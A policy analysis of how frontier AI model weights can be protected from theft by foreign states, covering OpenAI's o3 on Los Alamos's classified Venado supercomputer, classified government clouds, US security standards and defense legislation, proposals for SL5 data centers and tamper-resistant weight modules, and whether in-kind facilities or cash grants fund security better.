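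Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory was already describing the move in mid-May, in *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), while Vox dates it to August. On August 28 the laboratory announced that the move was complete and that o3 was running. So roughly three months passed between the delivery and the public launch.

By then o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had released it to the public in April and followed it with GPT-5 on August 7. While guards were escorting one copy of o3 to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, OpenAI was serving customers around the world from other copies in commercial data centers, so a thief who wanted the weights had little reason to target the laboratory.

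### What OpenAI can still see and update

OpenAI probably can't monitor requests on Venado or replace the model whenever it likes, as it can with its API. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, Vox reports, so OpenAI can't log what the scientists ask. Many of their questions now concern nuclear weapons, and OpenAI employees without the right clearance could not legally read those anyway.

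To update the model, OpenAI would most likely have to deliver new weights the way it delivered the first ones. OpenAI and the laboratory have said little publicly about how updates work. It isn't clear who approves a new version, whether OpenAI employees with security clearances help maintain the system, or whether OpenAI can require the laboratory to delete the old weights.

OpenAI can't watch the users, so it trusts the laboratory to supervise them. That seems reasonable for a few thousand vetted scientists, but OpenAI would probably learn of a problem with this copy only if the laboratory reported it.

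### What has happened at Los Alamos since

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly scientists came to depend on the model. They use it from their desktop computers like any other chatbot. The laboratory's plans for Venado include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos announced that the laboratories were using the models more.

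However, moving Venado to a classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects that had been using it. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos is getting two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but in mid-July NNSA was still presenting its plans for them in the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

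A developer that isolated its main training cluster might likewise have to pay for a second set of computers for researchers who could not get access to the first.

### Commercial clouds for classified work

Amazon has run clouds for classified work since 2014, when it opened its first Top Secret region (a group of data centers operated as a unit). It opened a Secret region in 2017. Amazon says the 2014 region was the first commercial cloud for classified work that was air-gapped, or physically disconnected from public networks.

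In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers and begin construction in 2026. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its service for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon did not say how it would divide the capacity, so the classified share could be small. Agencies will be able to run Anthropic's Claude and other models there, and train or customize their own models.

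Amazon would pay for construction and recover the money by charging agencies. The government would get a great deal of secure computing without having to build it, but a frontier developer would not automatically get any, because Amazon is offering the new capacity to government customers. Anthropic could supply Claude to an agency in the Top Secret region, but the plan does not provide for training the next Claude there.

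Other companies are entering the same business. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is partnering with the defense contractor Leidos and will run its cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. These data centers may come closer to the draft SL5 standard's physical requirements than anything announced for the land DOE is leasing out.

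These clouds are also evidence that private companies can run isolated data centers if a customer insists on it. But agencies mostly want to run finished models. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks concern the harder task of developing models on them, because researchers change their code and data all day and want to use tools from the internet as they work.

The Pentagon has also opened its classified networks to more suppliers. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Anthropic was not on the list. By September, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified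 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A developer can't count on this kind of protection for long if the agency can switch to a competitor.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order told DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would bring together the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The order gave DOE 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

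The platform has to follow the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, but the order did not set a specific level of protection for a developer's weights. A model used for open research on the platform could be much less protected than o3 is on Venado, even though the same department is responsible for both.

The clearest signs of progress are funding and hardware. Vox described Genesis as a $320 million initiative, but in July 2026 *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) put the figure at $5 billion. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of the projects, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer,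 went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November. Its work ranges from nuclear fusion to weather prediction, so much of it is probably unclassified.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with DOE in December 2025 that covers the Genesis Mission. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) explains that the two sides will share information and may agree on specific projects later. OpenAI wants its models to help scientists, and wants to learn from those scientists where the models fall short. Access to the laboratories' experts and experiments could be a valuable research benefit, but the memorandum does not offer OpenAI a secure place to train its models.

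### Training on classified data

Models on classified networks have mostly processed secret material without being trained on it. An analyst can have a model summarize a secret report without changing the model's weights. Training on the report would change the weights, so the model might later use or repeat the report's contents without being given it again.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the developer would provide a copy of its model, and the training would take place in a data center accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It would keep ownership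 of the data, and the developer's employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance.

Leaks inside the government are a bigger worry here than leaks to the public. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that a model shared across the Defense Department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). Even staff with the right clearance are not entitled to see everything at that level. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, gave Fortune (2026) the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If a model is trained on reports about both subjects, nobody can reliably separate them.

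The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of people allowed to see the same secrets, but then it would have to store, guard and update many copies. It could instead leave the secrets out of the weights and let the model look up only the documents each user is allowed to read. That keeps the existing access rules in force, though the model might give worse answers about the material.

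Training on classified data would also make the military model separate from the commercial one. The new weights would presumably be classified, so the developer could not take them back to its own data centers. Each time the developer released a better commercial model, the Pentagon would have to repeat the training or keep using the old version. The developer's commercial weights would remain as exposed as before.

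By September, according to Vincent, the Pentagon had begun early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. These models may not have been trained on classified data, since a company can tune a model for military work with unclassified manuals and invented exercises.

### How these systems compare with a frontier training campus

Venado is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Nvidia rates a Grace Hopper chip at up to 1,000 watts and the other type of chip in Venado at about 500, so at full power they need roughly:

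2,560 × 1,000 watts + 920 × 500 watts ≈ 3 million watts, or 3 megawatts

OpenAI plans about 8 gigawatts of capacity at Portsmouth, more than 2,600 times Venado's. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years, so even a single supply deal can far exceed Venado's capacity.

| System | Computing power | Multiple of Venado | Main user |
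| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venado | About 3 MW, estimated from its chips | 1 | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| TensorWave's deal with OpenAI | 457 MW | About 150 | OpenAI |
| Portsmouth, first phase | 800 MW | About 270 | OpenAI |
| Amazon's government expansion | Nearly 1,300 MW | About 430 | Government agencies |
| Portsmouth, complete | About 8,000 MW | About 2,700 | OpenAI |

A small machine is enough to run a model. Each Grace Hopper chip in Venado has about 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips could hold a one-terabyte model, with a few more needed for the calculations. Venado could run many copies at once.

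Training can require far more computing power than Venado has. A hypothetical training run that keeps 100,000 such chips busy for three months would take almost ten years on Venado's 2,560 chips, and the model would be out of date long before it was finished.

Amazon's expansion is the only one of these government projects that approaches the size of a frontier campus. It is bigger than the first phase at Portsmouth and about a sixth the size of the full Portsmouth project. But Amazon will spread it over several regions and many agencies, and some of it will be unclassified. A single frontier training run would need a large part of that capacity in one place, and the agencies would have to give it up for months.

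### Who benefits from the protection

The government has good reasons to pay for these systems. Los Alamos can't send nuclear weapons data to a commercial chatbot, so it needs a model that runs where the data is stored. The closed network is there mainly to protect the government's secrets, but it also protects the model's weights because they are on the same machine.

The developer gets a customer and some useful experience. OpenAI has now moved weights by hand and had a model running for more than a year on a network it does not control, and it would need both skills if it ever isolated its best models. But its other copies are no safer, and the extra copy makes theft slightly more likely overall. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing a model from the developer's own data centers and an independent 1 percent chance of stealing it from a laboratory.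 The chance of losing at least one copy rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent.

Under the additionality test, Venado adds almost nothing to the security of o3 as a commercial product. But the laboratory's security makes it possible to use a model on nuclear secrets, which OpenAI could not have done in its own data centers at any reasonable cost.

A developer would get more protection from the government for a model it did not intend to sell. Los Alamos already stores some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, away from any accessible network, and could presumably store model weights the same way. Cleared scientists could use the model on a machine like Venado. But the developer would have to delete its own copies or isolate them just as well, and would then need the government's permission, or at least cooperation, to work on its own model.

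## Proposals for data centers built to resist state attackers

The US government has called for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states, but only for its own military and intelligence work. Since July 2025 it has produced draft standards, rules for defense contractors and instructions to cooperate with AI companies. None of these gives a private developer a secure place to train its models. Several outside proposals would, ranging from a tamper-resistant device that a developer could install anywhere to government-owned sites costing tens of billions of dollars.

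### What the AI Action Plan recommended

The White House's AI plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, recommends building high-security data centers for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The data centers must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to a passage quoted in GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. RAND describes the attacker at SL5 in almost the same way, so the plan in effect asks for SL5 without using the term.

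Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), are to write technical standards for these sites. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) reports that these agencies are to work with industry and, where appropriate, with government-funded research centers.

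The plan covers private developers in a different part. Curl's index of the plan's tasks includes one that calls for CAISI, the intelligence agencies and two departments to collaborate with the private sector on AI security. The task is vague enough that the agencies could claim to have completed it after a few briefings.

The White House seems to have put more effort into other parts of the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the plan's three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, a list that does not include protecting models from theft.

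### Standards come before buildings

Most of the visible progress has been on standards. NIST listed standards work among its tasks in March (NIST, 2026). In July it held a two-day online workshop on secure AI data centers and published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST, 2026), which CAISI wrote with NIST's information technology laboratory.

The law firm Wiley's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), presents the draft as the response to the Action Plan's call for standards. It describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps, with basic recommendations that build on NIST's other work. A company could use such a document to look for weaknesses in its plans, but probably not to prove that a building would stop a top state attacker. The SL5 Task Force's draft is far more specific about what to build.

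The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) points out that existing data center standards fit AI poorly. A frontier training site holds weights, algorithms, training data and hugely expensive equipment in one place. It therefore attracts capable states and sophisticated insiders, whom operators of ordinary data centers have less reason to plan for.

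A presidential memo of June 2026 went further. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that it told agencies to protect the most capable models, and the data centers where they run, from hostile states. That seems to include privately held models, which the Action Plan's high-security data centers would not cover. The memo could lead to real counterintelligence help or only to more warnings, depending on how the agencies carry it out.

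### The defense authorization acts

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025, and its most important provision for model weights is Section 1513. That section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the defense secretary to write security rules for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The rules must address risks including disloyal staff, counterfeit parts and theft. The strictest tier must protect AI about as well as the government protects its national security systems, the computers it uses for intelligence, weapons and classified work. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts.

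The section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, including the weights, source code and methods behind it. If the Pentagon buys a commercial model, the rules might apply in the developer's own data centers, where they would also protect the commercial weights. But the secretary must tailor the rules narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so the final version may be much weaker.

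Section 1513 is closer to regulation than to a subsidy. The secretary must identify ways to fund the framework, but the section provides no money, so developers would bear the cost unless they could charge the Pentagon more. They could also avoid the rules by not selling to the Pentagon.

Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA may work with companies on a voluntary basis and may provide "any computing resources the Director determines appropriate". This is the closest either section comes to offering facilities. The director might be able to read it broadly enough to cover a small secure cluster for experiments, but hardly a frontier training run.

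A bill in Congress, summarized by congress.wiki (2025), would have had the agency study when security needs might become so high that the government had to be heavily involved. The study would have included a what-if plan for building highly secure, government-run AI systems. A related proposal, which ClearanceJobs compared to a security officer's checklist, addressed insider threats and the protection of model weights. Section 6601 as enacted covers none of these topics.

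The act also requires the Pentagon, under Section 1531, to ensure that data centers on military bases account for energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

The fiscal 2027 act may be stricter with tenants. The House Armed Services Committee rejected data center amendments in June (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). But the version the House passed in July would ban certain foreign-made circuit boards, chips and other components from data centers on land leased from the Pentagon. The Army warned that the ban could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment (Newsmax, 2026, *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*).

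The House is right to worry about tampered components, but a developer that dislikes the ban can build on private land and use the banned components there. The Army would then lose a tenant, and the model would be no safer.

The ban was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate bill that had passed only in committee. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House's defense spending bill would separately require scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases.

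### What Executive Order 14409 offers developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not offer AI developers a guarded site, staff vetting or a security service of their own.

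Most of its practical help goes to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, which are to get easier access to cybersecurity tools. A new clearinghouse will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and AI companies may choose to take part. AI developers run much of the same software as other organizations, so they should benefit from the fixes too.

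The order's main request to developers is early access to their models. A classified test will measure models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director will decide which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can let the government use these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These conditions protect the model while officials have access to it, but they don't protect the weights in the developer's data center.

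### Four plans that would cover private developers

Four outside plans would protect models that companies train for their own use. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed "special compute zones" in early 2025. It also published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan by RAND's Sella Nevo for a national effort to reach SL5. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for government-secured clusters. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the advisory firm Gladstone AI, examined what a government-backed project to build superintelligence would need.

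| Plan | What the government supplies | What the developer owes | Cost and schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special compute zones | Land, permits, loans for power plants, help with security | Security strong enough for the most sophisticated attackers | Secure 5-gigawatt clusters in three to five years |
| SL5 sprint | Research, pilot sites, then full data centers that it owns | Nothing at first; later use could be voluntary, rewarded or required | Tens of billions of dollars; coordinated work over two to three years |
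| Aschenbrenner | Sites guarded like military bases, clearances, testing by the NSA | Research under strict isolation, and eventually a place in a national project | A national project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Gladstone AI | Intelligence, and advice from people who know how states attack | New data centers with security designed in | Security work begins before construction |

### Special compute zones

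A company that adopts strict security alone may fall behind its rivals. The Institute for Progress therefore proposes that the government offer all of them faster access to power and require strong security in return. If every leading company accepted, none would lose ground to the others.

Each zone would allow clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Speed is a valuable thing to offer because a chip costs far more than the electricity it uses. In the institute's example, a chip and its share of the data center cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the chip's electricity costs about $550 a year. A chip that sits idle for one month because the power isn't ready wastes about $940, more than the cost of a year and a half of electricity.

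The government would speed things up partly through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Manufacturers of gas turbines and transformers, for example, would have to fill data centers' orders before others. The institute thinks agencies might also be able to use the act to waive some environmental reviews. This reading is bold because projects under the act have so far had to go through those reviews.

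In return, companies would follow existing standards, such as FedRAMP's high-impact rules and the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. The institute concedes that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. It wants agencies to add protection by helping to design the data centers, screening staff, tracking shipments of equipment, and sending government hackers to test the defenses. The CHIPS Act of 2022 also attached security conditions to federal money. Chipmakers that received funds had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the rules.

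The bargain fails if companies can get the help without the conditions. In its submission on the Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) urged the government to tie its assistance to security. Executive Order 14318 then offered faster permits and possible loans without security conditions. Companies can also move to private land, as SB Energy is doing with most of the Portsmouth campus. The institute's design partly addresses this, because a zone can include private land and the conditions would come with the loans and permits. But the government would have to stop giving the same help to companies that don't accept the conditions.

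The schedule of three to five years comes from *Compute in America*, a talk by Datta, who advocates the proposal. Bazilian and Owens (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, arguing that federal control of a site removes just one bottleneck and that developers still have to get through leasing, environmental review, power, financing and construction. The zones are meant to shorten several of those steps, but no one has yet tried any of the legal shortcuts on a data center of this size.

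Security requirements would also have to compete with other conditions on tenants. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes requiring tenants to use only renewable power, which would exclude gas and nuclear plants, and to protect local electricity customers from higher costs. Each added condition makes the offer less attractive, so a government that insisted on both renewable power and strong security might attract very few tenants.

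### A sprint toward SL5

Nevo proposes that the government build the secure data centers itself. CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would first study whether to convert existing buildings or build new ones. One of the departments would then fund small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. Finally, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centers, which it would own and run with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories.

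For a frontier developer, the pilot sites are the most practical part of the plan. They would test equipment, host government work, and provide emergency hosting for any model found after training to be too important to leave where it was. As Venado shows, a small site is enough to run a model.

But an emergency shelter protects a model only after it arrives. If the model spent four months in training at a site with SL3 protection, a capable state had four months to copy it. The developer would also have to find and erase every other copy, including those on researchers' laptops. The shelter would work much better if developers agreed in advance which test results would trigger a move, and kept few copies until the tests were done.

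Nevo proposes that the government create the option of SL5 without making anyone use it yet. This is a reply to the objection that strict security slows AI development. Researchers would develop the tools now, and companies or agencies would deploy them when a model became important enough. This removes most of the early burden on developers, but it postpones the hardest decision until a company has a valuable new model and the strongest commercial reasons to keep it on ordinary servers.

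Time is a bigger problem. Nevo is also a senior author of the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which puts SL5 at least five years away. Both estimates could be right if the sprint produces tools and pilot sites in two to three years and the full data centers come later. Even so, IST expects that on the current path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Much of the sprint would help developers that never moved. In the Institute for Progress version of the plan, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would carry out quarterly test attacks on important AI systems. The testers would use break-ins, deception and unpublished software flaws, and sometimes start with an employee's login to imitate an insider. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite weak software automatically, because a leading developer can have billions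 of lines of code.

### The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that AI companies had no chance of keeping out a determined state attacker on their own. He wanted training clusters cut off from outside networks, researchers working in SCIFs (secure facilities for handling classified information), and the NSA constantly attacking the defenses to test them. He expected the government to eventually run a national AI project, with the leading researchers moved to a secure location.

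His answer to the objection about speed is more direct than Nevo's. He accepted that a company that slowed its research by 10 percent for security might lose the commercial race. But if every American company did the same, he argued, the country would still move at 90 percent of its pace and keep the results to itself, while full speed would give it no lead if China stole everything.

The argument is strong if theft is otherwise likely and the security works, but weaker if security takes much more than 10 percent. Venado's move to a classified network cut off some research projects completely, and even OpenAI's milder isolation was expensive. The argument also assumes that all the leading companies slow down together, which would require a law that Congress has not passed or an agreement that the companies have not made.

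Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI put more weight on sabotage. They warned that an attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could disable a data center worth billions for months, and that operators may never be able to bring existing data centers up to the highest level of security. They wanted data center designers to learn from people who had planned such attacks for the US government.

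New buildings can't protect models trained before the buildings open, and large ones take years to build. But the point about retrofitting applies to sites now being planned. At Portsmouth, sealed rooms and shielding would presumably cost much less if SB Energy added them to the plans now than if it had to rebuild around running computers in 2030.

### A vault or a shared facility

A vault for stored weights would be the simplest facility to build. The government would supply a guarded room, and the developer would bring an encrypted drive and keep the key. Neither side could then use the model alone. A vault would suit backups and models that a developer decided not to release, but it would add little protection for a model also running elsewhere.

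A shared facility for the most sensitive training would cost far more, but several developers could share the cost. Gekker and colleagues suggest the Department of Energy and its laboratories as natural partners because they already protect nuclear secrets. Their agenda recommends that the government help pay for security that mainly benefits the country. It also recommends an independent audit to keep either side from taking over, perhaps under a joint board of officials and companies.

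Rivals sharing a building would have to trust each other and take turns. If each training run needed the whole facility for three months, the facility could host four runs a year. A developer that was ready just after a competitor had started would have to wait three months or train somewhere less secure.

The partnership would also have to outlast several changes of government. Gekker and colleagues note that existing partnerships of this kind often have contracts longer than 20 years. The first executive order on federal AI sites, however, lasted six months. A developer would be unwise to design its research around a shared facility without a long contract and funding that Congress had already approved.

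### Hardware that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues also describe a "secure weight module", a device that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them inside a sealed case. Banks do something similar on a small scale when they keep encryption keys in devices that can use a key without revealing it.

The module would first prove cryptographically that it was genuine, and the developer would then load the weights into write-once memory. A user's request would enter through a narrow interface, and only the answer would come out. Dedicated circuits would compute the answer in a separate area of memory, with no physical path for copying the weights there. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

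An ordinary AI server relies on dozens of components to keep weights secret, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system or drivers to attack. It would be simple enough that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure, which is unrealistic for a normal AI chip.

The module is designed for models that serve the public, which guarded sites protect least well. A developer could put thousands of modules in commercial data centers, and stealing one would not give a thief the weights. The design goal is to keep the performance loss below 10 percent. A 10 percent loss would mean using about 11 percent more chips to handle the same traffic.

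Customers could still learn about the model from its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module return only the few most likely words instead of the full list of probabilities, add a little random noise, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades proving that devices that hold encryption keys leak almost nothing, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

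The module would not protect training, which constantly changes the weights, so a developer would still need a secure site for that. Someone also has to hold the keys that control which modules can load a model, and if the government held them, it could gain power over the model without owning a building.

Leading firms estimate that developing cases that can resist tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years from production. That is no faster than building a pilot site, but a finished design could protect many data centers.

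The experts in the July 2026 study rated the module and public-private partnerships highly for importance, but neither made their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also considered the work's difficulty and how much others are already doing. Specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second on that list, although staff from Irregular, which sells such tests, helped design the study. Government-supported background checks for AI staff ranked tenth. Agencies could provide the specifications and background checks without waiting for a new data center.

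## Protected facilities compared with cash grants

An isolated government facility could protect a frontier model better than almost any cash grant, as long as the developer kept no copy anywhere less secure. Few developers could meet that condition while selling access to the same model. For models that serve customers, spending on the developer's existing networks and staff would probably improve security more than space at a federal site. But the largest developers already have plenty of money, so a grant to one of them adds security only if it changes what the company buys.

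### Why economists usually favor cash

Governments face a similar choice in welfare policy, where they can give poor families money or things like food and housing. Currie and Gahvari (2007) review the research in *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*. Economists have traditionally favored cash because it leaves the recipient free to choose. A family can spend $500 in cash on food or rent, but can't easily pay the rent with $500 worth of food.

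That argument is about what is best for the recipient. A government that subsidizes AI security mostly wants to protect everyone else, so it cares more about how much protection developers end up with than about what they would prefer. Providing goods instead of cash can increase that protection, though often by less than one might expect.

In one of Currie and Gahvari's numerical examples, a poor person has an income of 100 and spends half of it on a good that richer people want the poor to have. Each unit costs 1. If the government gives this person 125 in cash, they have 225 to spend and buy 112.5 units of the good. If the government gives them 125 units of the good instead, they stop buying it and spend all their income on other things. They end up with only 12.5 more units than they would have bought with the cash.

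Currie and Gahvari cite a study by Sinai and Waldfogel, which found that for every three public homes the government provided, private builders put up two fewer. A developer given a guarded building could likewise cancel guards and sensors it had planned to pay for. A fully isolated data center would probably displace less private spending, since developers show little sign of building one themselves.

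Requiring a developer to spend a grant on security may not raise its total security spending much. Suppose a developer already spends $200 million a year on security and receives a $50 million security grant. It can cut its own security spending by $50 million, buy chips with that money, and still show auditors genuine receipts for the grant. Food stamps work much like cash for the same reason, since American families typically get stamps worth less than they would spend on food anyway.

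### When goods beat money

Goods have a clearer advantage over cash when the giver values them more than the recipient does. Currie and Gahvari think this is one of the main reasons governments give so much aid in kind. AI security fits this case well, since most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

Recipients may also spend the money on other things. Currie and Gahvari report that an American program that provides food for mothers and young children has clearly improved infant health, while much larger cash payments under an older welfare program had no effect on birth weight. A developer in a hurry to release its next model might likewise spend a security grant on chips, but it couldn't do that with a guarded room. It could still rent the room out, so the government would need a say over subleases, as DOE required at Oak Ridge.

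Cash grants cannot buy some goods, such as security clearances and classified warnings. When other goods are in short supply, grants can push up their prices. Currie and Gahvari mention an argument for sending food to famine areas instead of money, because the extra food keeps prices down. Few engineers know how to defend a network against a state, so if every frontier developer received a grant to hire them, much of the money could go into higher salaries. A government facility would need the same engineers, but one team there could serve several developers.

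Aid in kind also protects the recipient if prices rise. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price of rice leaves another 13 million Indian households short of calories, which implies that poor and rural households are better off receiving rice than cash. If the government promised a developer a shielded room, it would bear the risk of higher construction costs.

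The inconvenience of a protected facility can help the government reach the right recipients. Almost any company would accept cash, but only one that cared a lot about security would move its researchers into a building without internet access. Economists call this self-targeting. Cheap land with a good power connection does not have this effect, because companies want it for reasons other than security.

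However, a promise of help can make people less careful, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. If developers expect the government to take in any model that turns out to be dangerous, they have less reason to secure their own sites. The government could reduce this problem by admitting only developers that have already reached a certain security level, such as SL3.

### Whether developers are short of money

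A $1 billion security grant would increase Anthropic's cash by less than 1 percent. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that revenue now exceeds what Anthropic pays for computing.

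Not all of that cash is spare. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times what it had in the bank. Other developers may be in a weaker position. Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent at Portsmouth. A small developer might be unable to afford better security, so a grant to it would have high additionality, but its models would usually be less attractive to thieves.

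For the leading companies, lost time probably costs more than security equipment. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this won't want to slow its researchers in exchange for any grant the government is likely to offer. If Anthropic's commitments were spread evenly over ten years, a simplifying assumption, a month of computing would cost about $6.7 billion. A security change that idled a tenth of the computers for a month would waste about $670 million, not counting any ground lost to competitors.

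Lost time is a problem for both kinds of subsidy. A grant can pay for equipment but can't recover a lost month, and moving into a government building could take much longer than that.

### What guards and secure buildings cost

Guarding a site costs little by the standards of frontier AI. Huotari (2013) reported in *NSPS now provides security services at DOE sites in Oak Ridge* that one contract covered a national laboratory, the former K-25 plant, a federal building and part of the surrounding land for about $36 million a year. The table compares this cost with other published figures.

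| What the money covers | Published cost |
| --- | --- |
| Guards at several DOE sites in Oak Ridge, from 2013 | $182 million over five years |
| Security at the Y-12 weapons plant in 2012 | About $150 million planned for the year |
| Infrastructure at military launch ranges | Nearly $1.4 billion over five years |
| Amazon's AI and supercomputing for government, only partly classified | Up to $50 billion |
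| Nevo's plan to reach SL5, including research and pilot sites | Tens of billions of dollars |

At the 2013 price, guarding a site for the 20 years of OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth would cost about $730 million, or around 0.15 percent of the $500 billion that the campus might cost. Even if guards now cost three times as much, a developer building on that scale could easily hire its own. Federal protection would therefore save it only a very small share of its costs.

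There seems to be no published price for a complete SL5 data center. The cost of guards is a poor estimate of the total because it excludes shielding, special hardware and vetting. Slower research might be a greater drawback than any of these expenses.

### The case for grants

Grants can fund security wherever a developer stores its model weights. They can pay to remove stray copies from researchers' laptops, isolate a network in a rented data center, or tighten access for outside contractors, some of whom obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026. Grants can also improve systems already running, before a new facility could get permits and power.

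The government could avoid some of the waste by paying part of the cost of each added protection instead of a fixed sum. Suppose a second layer of network security costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to the developer but much more to the country. The developer won't buy it at full price. If the government pays half, the developer's share falls to $50 million, which is less than the layer is worth to it, and the government gets the whole layer for the other $50 million.

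This works only if officials can guess what the developer would have done anyway. If the same layer were worth $120 million to the developer, the government would have spent $50 million for nothing. Developers know more about their own plans than officials do, and they have an incentive to describe a planned purchase as one they can't afford.

With a cash grant, auditors can easily confirm that a developer bought a security device, but it is harder to tell whether the device works. The government could withhold part of the grant until its own hackers have tried and failed to break into the system. With a government facility, inspectors can see how well the security works but not whether the developer has left another copy of its model somewhere else.

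Grants are also easier to change than facilities. If AI models become much better at finding flaws in software, officials can move next year's money from physical security to network security. A large secure building would tie up the budget for decades, even if attackers stopped attempting physical break-ins.

### The case for a facility

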